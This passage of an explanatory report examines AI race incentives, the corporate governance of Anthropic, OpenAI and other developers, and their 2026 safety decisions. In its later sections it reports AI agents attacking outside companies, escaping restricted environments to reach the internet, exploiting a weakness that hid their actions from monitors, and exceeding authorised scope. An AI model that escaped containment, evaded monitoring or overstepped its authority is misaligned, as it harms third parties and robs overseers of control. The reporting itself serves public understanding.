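3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Fudenberg and Koh name Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters of pacing, but not Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

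The first step is the only one a company can take alone, and it need not slow the company down. The other two would change the incentive to race, but they need agreement from rivals and governments. An executive can sincerely want a common rule and still race until there is one. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies calling for industry-wide rules need not be acting purely for the public good, because common limits relieve the pressure on a firm to sacrifice safety to keep up. That doesn't make the calls insincere or the rules a bad idea.

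The largest agreement to follow was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan, who in November called it the industry's latest response, expects it to lower risk only to the extent that the audits lead to more or better safety work. Each developer would still gain as much as before from going faster.

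### Seeing what a rival is building

A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so a rival may not notice that it has sped up. Suppose developers have slowed to match the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed. If one of them secretly races for six months before anyone finds out, it gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, developers keep to the slower pace only if racing is detected quickly enough. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could speed up detection.

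The earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues seems to point the other way. With two fully hostile teams and a maximum skill of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn how skilled they are. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. The results differ because the teams in this model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a cheat. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if developers already have an agreement to enforce, since without one they might only learn how close the race is.

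Even if developers reach an agreement, an evaluator must be able to tell the other developers what it finds. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report, which shows how hard that can be. The evaluator could instead publish a single measure of speed, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to detect a modest violation.

When evaluation is voluntary, the evaluator has access only with the developer's consent. A developer that decides to race can withdraw that consent, though rivals would presumably take this as a warning.

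An agreement could limit computing power instead, which is easier to observe because large data centres need a lot of chips and electricity. But developers use the same chips for serving customers, safety research and capability research, so an inspector who only counts chips can't tell these uses apart. In Gan's scenario, the common rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. A developer that secretly used 1% would have about 17 times the permitted amount and, on Gan's assumptions, would at first progress about four times as fast as one that complied. The inspector would have to distinguish that 1% from the 99% used within the rules.

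### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay better AI models could look like such a restriction. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for developers to cooperate, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Developers already do some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. An agreed pause is probably the riskiest legally, because it most directly limits what customers can buy.

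Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers from cooperating, even if they would win. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. For more than two decades, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, but they withdrew them in 2024. Gan points to newer Justice Department guidance, under which officials judge certain research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason". They weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

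Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to pace. In the two-developer game with *L* at 300, such an agreement raises each developer's expected payoff from −20 to 36. Gan defines the common rule as the one that maximises the developers' combined payoff, which is also what a cartel tries to maximise. Customers would wait longer for better products, a loss Gan does not count. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

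An agreement among developers can both reduce danger and enrich them, so their support for it doesn't show whether it is good. A limit on the pace of research is easier to defend than an agreement on prices, because higher prices for existing models would not improve safety. If a legislature set the limit, the developers would not need a private agreement that a court might strike down. The legislature could also decide how much delay the public should bear, which the companies have no right to decide for everyone.

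### China and the American position

A limit on American developers would not bind Chinese ones. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, describes how students who have just understood the argument about superintelligence ask why anyone is still building it. The usual answer is that somebody else would build it if "we" stopped, and in American politics that somebody is most often China.

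Governments have fewer ways than companies to bind one another, because no court can reliably enforce a treaty on a great power. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies game theory to the United States and China, much as earlier strategists applied it to nuclear weapons. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the two countries by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat might deter cheating, but it would also give two nuclear powers a new reason to attack each other, possibly based on mistaken intelligence about what a building contained.

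After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported. The channel could help prevent an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces," which suggests that his government was not seeking such a limit.

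American restraint might slow Chinese developers somewhat even without a treaty. If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories have trained models on its models' answers, slower American progress would give them less to copy. The effect would be limited because they can also do their own research, and it would weaken as they caught up.

### The case against slowing alone

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so the most reckless developers may reach superintelligence first. A careful leader that slows down alone could therefore make the world less safe. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen have each expressed a version of the worry that a rival would press ahead.

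Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful leader's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 20% risk. If the leader races and has a 90% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If only the leader slows down and its chance falls to 10%, the overall risk rises to 18.5%, so on these numbers slowing down alone is a serious mistake.

But if the rival's system carried a risk of 7%, slowing down would raise the overall risk only from 5.2% to 6.8%. The rival might also take more care once it no longer feared losing, which could easily outweigh this increase. In Gan's scenario, where all the developers are equally careful, one developer's restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. The argument for staying ahead therefore depends on evidence that the leader is much safer than its rivals. Tan's saviour premium is a reason to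 distrust a developer's own opinion on this, and an outside comparison of the developers' safety work would be better evidence.

The argument is also weaker against a short delay. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three of those months on safety and still be first. But it can't be sure how large its lead is while its rivals keep their best models private.

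## Who controls the developers

A developer that is able to slow down will do so only if someone inside it has the authority to order it and can keep their job afterwards. The race models treat each developer as a single player with one set of preferences, but a real company has founders, directors, investors and employees who may want different things. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual corporate structures in the hope that investors won't override safety. A parent company or a founder makes the decisions at Google, Meta and xAI.

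### What a public benefit corporation's directors must balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this legal form gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh harm to outsiders when it decides whether to release a model.

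Directors have latitude because the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets. Suppose a release would earn $5 billion but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected harm of $13 billion at the value regulators put on a life. The board would meet its duty if it cancelled the release, and probably also if it studied the evidence and went ahead. Delaware law protects directors who are well informed, have no conflict of interest and make a choice that some person of sound judgement could approve. Such a person could easily doubt the one-in-1,000 estimate, and so could approve the release.

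Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. At the price of Anthropic's public offering, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion, so listing made such a lawsuit far easier to bring. The family of someone killed in a catastrophe could seek damages under ordinary liability law, but still could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. A shareholder might also sue to make the company less cautious.

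Directors of ordinary companies can also be cautious if they can plausibly connect caution to long-term profit. Public benefit status therefore matters mostly when caution would clearly leave shareholders worse off. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, and CNBC later reported that it had dropped the status by May 2024.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

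Anthropic did not think being a public benefit corporation was enough, so in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The prospectus it filed in October 2026 describes five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to make decisions.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
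| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders' majority was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's successive drafts and finds that the first contained no founder share and left control with the Trust. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve a founder share.

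Dario Amodei controls the Class F share jointly with Anthropic's six other founders. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which explains the final prospectus, reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the share and that a majority usually decides, so four founders can direct 50.1% of the company's votes. Without a majority, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. Each founder also keeps ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the total vote, so all seven have about 61% if they agree.

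The founders can thus choose the three directors the Trust does not elect and defeat any general proposal from other shareholders, but they cannot remove the Trust's four directors in an ordinary vote. The Trust can't give the company orders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so, or replace them with others who would.

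Whether the Trust could survive a serious conflict is less certain. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. After reading the October prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, presumably through the limited votes that Class E gives employees. If he is right, the Trust can restrain the founders only while a substantial share of employees supports it.

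The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. On 7 October, the pseudonymous LessWrong user loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. During those months the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to elect, because the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. loops also complained that the agreement governing the Trust was still secret, so outsiders could not check how anyone might dissolve the Trust.

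*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, describes the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In October, the members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Drug companies know a lot about proving that a product is safe before selling it, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

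### When the founders leave

The founders' share does not expire, and its power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. With three founders remaining, two could direct 50.1% of the votes on an ordinary matter.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The whole handover would take about 18 months. Class A holders would then fill the three board seats the founders had filled, while the Trust would keep its four. The Standard reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers because a buyer can't replace all the directors at once.

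The Trust would be much stronger after this change, since no group of founders could outvote everyone else. But the most dangerous period may come before it. If AI automates most AI research within a few years, the current founders will probably make the important decisions.

### Warnings, spending commitments and a share price

newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article on the prospectus, highlights Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and, in his view, plays it down a good deal.

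Such warnings partly protect the company, because investors find it harder to claim later that they weren't told. The same protection could help a cautious board. Anthropic also warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense in the near term, so shareholders who bought after reading that have a weaker complaint if it does.

Other parts of the prospectus point towards faster development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so, and that it would not hold back the pace of development on its own. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the company has also committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,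 but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) cites a broader total from the amended filing of 2 November: about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised roughly another $105 billion in November from its public offering and a private share sale. That is more than three times the first year's commitments, so it could probably afford to withhold a single model for several months. But the full commitments are nearly four times the cash. Anthropic needs very large revenues for years to meet them, and a long halt would put the company at risk. The chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the companies that bought shares privately, and they would lose sales if Anthropic trained fewer models.

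Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and the first trade was at $111.50. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives a first-day close of just over $97. A founder with about 239 million shares lost around $3.5 billion on paper between the opening and the close, without any news about safety. When staff hear that a model will be delayed, they can now see within minutes how much money the decision costs them.

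On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it takes to be confident that the systems are safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is compatible with refusing to pace alone if he meant that Anthropic would fix its own unsafe models but not fall behind merely to slow the industry. Anthropic would still decide for itself when it is confident enough.

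### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised on terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, now runs the business. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest.

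On safety and security, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's because they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Because the Foundation is a charity, the two attorneys general can intervene on the public's behalf if it neglects its purpose. The public has no such representative at Anthropic.

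The main weakness is that the Foundation and the company are hardly separate. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company board they were supposed to supervise. The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, then worth about $130 billion. A halt that lowered their value by a tenth would have cost the Foundation $13 billion it could have spent on charity.

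The terms of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general can also change. In June 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was expected to go public and quoted a critic who would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement to get a better price for its shares. Fortune also described a paper that ranks Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but does not conclude that Anthropic has resolved the conflict between mission and investors.

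### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's history shows that a board's legal power may give it little control over a company. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They had full authority to dismiss him, and investors had no vote.

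Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to go. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Within five days Altman was back in charge, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

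A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused the dispute, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained themselves badly, and a board with clear evidence of danger might have kept more of the staff on its side. But withdrawing a profitable model would threaten the same people's money, and the evidence of danger would probably be disputed.

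Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and two months later OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee with him as a member. He left the committee that September, when it became an independent committee with the power to delay releases. This is an improvement, because the board can now hold back a model without dismissing the chief executive, which was the only strong measure the directors had in 2023. The pressure that defeated those directors remains, because a large share of the staff could still threaten to leave, and other developers would be eager to hire them.

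Anthropic's employees are in a similar position to OpenAI's in 2023. Those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, but most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A decision to stop a major model could lower the value of the shares they can't yet sell.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because its founders did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without a change in structure. Alphabet's advertising income makes it easier for the company to afford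 delaying a model, but it also has that advertising business to defend against rivals' chatbots.

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, though he owns a much smaller share of the stock. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders nonvoting shares, which would let Zuckerberg sell stock without reducing his control. A shareholder soon challenged the plan in court. The Legal 500 expects the challenge to fail, since Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg the votes.

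SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Musk runs the combined company and controls most of its votes. At each of Meta and xAI, one man has enough control that nobody could remove him for ordering a halt or force him to order one.

### Who could stop a profitable model

Suppose that a developer's most profitable model turns out to be too dangerous to keep selling.

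| Developer | Who could order a halt | Who could remove them | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive or a majority of the board | The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Trust can replace four directors | Each founder has about $23 billion in shares, but the trustees have none |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the board or the safety committee | The Foundation | The Foundation would lose charitable funds, and employees part of their savings |
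| Google | Alphabet's chief executive or board | Page and Brin, if they agree | Revenue, though advertising would continue |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, in practice | Much of his fortune is in Meta shares |
| xAI | Musk | Nobody, in practice | Much of his fortune is in the parent company |

If a halt cut Anthropic's share price by 20%, each founder would lose more than $4 billion. That may matter less to them than its size suggests, since they would still have about $18 billion each, and Amodei has written that all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Outside directors have much less at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 9,410 shares for Reed Hastings, the lead independent director. Those shares were worth about $900,000 at the first day's close.

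The Trust's directors have much less money at stake than the executives, so it is easier for them to order a costly halt. But they work part-time and learn about the models mainly from those executives, and they can't halt a model over a danger that nobody reports to them. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about its safety processes.

The leaders of AI developers also stand to lose more than money from a halt. OpenAI said that Altman received no shares in the 2025 restructuring, so he apparently had less to lose financially than any Anthropic founder. He would still lose his lead over his rivals, and perhaps his place in history. If these motives mainly drive the people in charge, appointing board members who hold no shares only partly solves the problem.

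### Does founder control protect safety?

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for giving them half the votes is that investors would otherwise use theirs to demand faster growth. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, according to the company, the structure will make it harder to force through a merger or vote directors out. It may also protect the Trust, because investors would need the founders' help to abolish the Trust if they still have a way to do so and if the Class F share counts in that vote.

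*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and access to a very small group. The founders may be wrong about a danger, and shareholders who disagree can do little except sell their shares. Anthropic acknowledged that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

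The objection to founder control is stronger because that control protects whatever the founders decide. Zuckerberg's votes would protect him equally if he delayed a model for safety or released one against the advice of his whole board. Founder control is therefore only as good for safety as the founders' judgement, and people who have spent years building a system are not the most neutral judges of whether to stop it. Anthropic's Trust partly addresses this problem because it can appoint a board majority that disagrees with the founders, but Meta and xAI have no equivalent.

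Investors are also just one source of pressure. The incentive to race comes from rivals, so it would be just as strong if each developer's founders owned it outright.

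## What developers did when safety was costly

In 2026 the leading developers repeatedly had to choose between being careful and earning more or moving faster. These choices are better evidence about their incentives than their statements are, but only where caution meant giving up substantial revenue or time, since almost any company will fix a danger when it loses little by doing so.

A delay usually costs much less than a lasting loss of revenue. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion a year. Holding it back for 25 days would cost about $700 million, or more if customers switch to a rival and stay, while never selling it would cost $10 billion every year.

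A developer that acts before anything has gone wrong has fewer selfish reasons to do so, because once outsiders know about an accident, regulators, customers and investors are watching and carrying on as before would harm the developer too. The public record is also skewed, because developers announce their pauses but have little reason to announce the tests they skipped.

### The promise to pause

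Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The pledge required little of Anthropic while its models were far from the danger level. Honouring it later could have made the company fall behind its competitors, as a developer that holds back alone does in Gan's model. Anthropic made the pledge in 2023 and withdrew it when its models were much closer to the danger level, as one would expect if the pledge conflicted with its incentives.

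A more favourable explanation is that Anthropic thought the world would be less safe if only the careful developers stopped. But a developer could use that reasoning to keep going whenever it has a close rival, and the developer itself judges how close the rival is.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, rated nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, as Anthropic had. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The index's reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

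When four competitors weaken the same promise, shared pressure is a better explanation than the character of any one of them. That pressure remains, and in its October prospectus Anthropic still told investors that it would not slow development unilaterally.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations on 3 September. It planned to release the model to ChatGPT subscribers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

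OpenAI had been preparing for longer than two days, which makes the two-day gap seem less reckless. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls.

If OpenAI had withheld Astra altogether, it would have been without its flagship product. Restricting the cyber features lost it only the customers who wanted them, probably a small part of the market. So OpenAI chose the form of caution that let it keep most of the revenue. That may well have been the right decision, since a person who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need a model that can break into a hardened browser. But whether it was right depends on whether the restrictions hold, and OpenAI made that judgement itself while profiting from the release.

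### Models and training runs held back

The developers also held several models and training runs back.

| Action in 2026 | What had already happened | What the developer gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations | No known accident with the model | About two months of general sales | A safeguarded successor went on sale in June |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and some training | Its models had entered outside companies' systems | Several weeks of that work | It released new models in September |
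| OpenAI pauses part of its training in August | The Hugging Face attack was public | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The largest run started on 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in September | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had done badly in internal tests | The planned October release | It is unclear whether OpenAI will release it later |

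Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a developer will give up revenue for safety before anyone forces it to. The Future of Life Institute writes that the model found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, with some runs costing under $50. Many customers would have paid for that capability. In early April, Anthropic gave the model only to a handful of trusted organisations because of what attackers could do with it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

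Other motives could have produced the same decision. A developer short of computing power has to ration a large new model anyway, and a product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of free publicity. An outsider can't tell how much these motives mattered compared with concern about safety. The restriction was also temporary, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the successor with safeguards, in June. Within days the government ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, then lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

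The other cases came after something had gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic's researchers at first took the Hugging Face attack as proof that their own approach was safer. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies too. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. In a 31 August post, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Continuing would have risked lawsuits from any other company its agents broke into, so a purely selfish company would probably have done the same.

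On 21 July OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and on 18 August it announced its first pause. Outsiders also found incidents before the company disclosed them. In September a coalition of researchers said it had evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind a May cyberattack on a popular software service.

The September pause was broader, and OpenAI seems to have acted faster. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's account of what it did next. It set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found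 and resumed training. It also said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially use while hiding from OpenAI's monitors.

This was useful work, and the pause gave OpenAI time to do it. But OpenAI alone decided that 11 days were enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

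The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, so it lost research time but not current revenue. According to the race models, losing time can be damaging if a rival uses it to get ahead. But Anthropic had also stopped some of its training that summer, which made the delay less damaging for both companies.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may turn out to be its most expensive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted before releasing the model to the public, which counts in its favour. But business customers would not want such a model either, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can delete their files as well as attack strangers. Since commercial and public interests overlap here, the decision is little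 evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that its customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Unlike the other cases, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to more than a delay. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks collapsed. In February President Trump announced he had ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

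The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, roughly what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter of 2026. The designation threatened much more than that because it lets the government bar contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products, and many large companies do some federal work. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

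Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two different statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the company won in August in California, where the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking publicly. In September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation alone is enough to keep contractors at risk.

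The second court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, which is true of almost any developer. It also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused the government's tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. A court can therefore treat a developer's safeguards as evidence that its product is a security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

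Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force for now. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon official Emil Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader restriction than the two limits Anthropic describes.

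This is the hardest of the 2026 episodes to explain by profit. The company could have signed, since its competitors were also seeking defence work. It may have refused partly because it would have lost employees by signing. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it permitted "killer drones", according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. If researchers are scarce and hold such views, refusing helps a company keep them.

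The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic accepted heavy losses to keep two limits, but neither would have prevented deaths like those the Future of Life Institute describes, in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children and in which Anthropic's system may have played a part. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

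### Lobbying and election money

Developers can also avoid burdensome precautions by preventing laws that would require them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic obtained amendments that weakened the bill before giving it lukewarm support. A year later Anthropic endorsed California's milder SB 53, while OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted European or federal commitments.

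Sam Altman's public position moved in the same direction. In 2023 he urged the Senate to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's record of executives' statements. OpenAI had become far more valuable in those two years, so it had more to lose if it was refused a licence, though Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as competition from China. OpenAI has since called for global institutions that could slow development when needed, which would bind its rivals as well.

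Two political networks tried to influence AI regulation through the 2026 elections, mostly using super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main donors. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so their donations are better evidence of an executive's interests than of OpenAI's policy. The other network, Public First, wants stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic and Dario Amodei.

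Public First spent over $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These are small sums for the industry. If a safety law would cost $1 billion by delaying a single release, spending $54 million would break even if it lowered the chance of that law by 5.4 percentage points.

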